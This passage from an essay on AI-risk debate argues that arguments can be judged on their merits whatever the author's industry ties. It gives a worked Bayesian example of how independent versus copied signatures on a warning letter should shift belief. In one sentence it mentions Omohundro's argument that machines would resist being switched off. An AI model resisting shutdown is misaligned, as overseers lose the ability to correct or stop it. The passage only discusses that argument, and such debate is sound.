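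The same rule would count against Abdalla and Abdalla's own paper. Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he interned at Google, which is a tie to industry under the definition they used for professors. He also received money from an institute that gets about a third of its funding from companies. That would be a silly reason to throw out the paper's percentages, since anyone can look up the CVs and count again.

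Readers can judge much of the case about AI in this way. They don't need to know who employed Steve Omohundro to look for the flaw in his argument about machines that resist being switched off. Some sceptics take the same approach. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviews the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk, and concludes that people should think less about the worst imaginable outcome and more about how AI is built into society. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is just as sceptical of doomsday talk, observes that people treat AI developers' alarm as proof of either danger or a scheme, depending on what they already believed. It favours examining how a catastrophe might happen instead.

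Where a concern comes from matters when people have to take somebody's word for it because they can't examine the reasons themselves. Sacks told the two companies, "I don't see what you see in the lab", and almost no one else outside them does either. In 2015 it was also hard, though less so, for outsiders to know how close DeepMind thought it was to human-level AI.

A consensus is only worth something if its members made up their own minds. Suppose a reader puts the chance that some danger is real at 10%, and a well-informed professor would sign a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. One signature should then raise the reader's estimate to 25%, and signatures from three professors who decide separately should raise it to 75%. If the second and third sign only because the first did, the estimate should stay at 25%. The signature of a company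 that would have signed in either case, for the publicity, should not change the estimate. Discounting an interested party therefore means ignoring its signature, not treating it as evidence that the danger is imaginary.

The open letter depends heavily on this kind of trust. It contains hardly any argument, only an appeal to consensus and a list of famous names, so it matters a lot who those people were and who had influenced them. The drafters gave their reasons in the priorities document, and a reader can judge most of those reasons without knowing that Demis Hassabis had commented on a draft.
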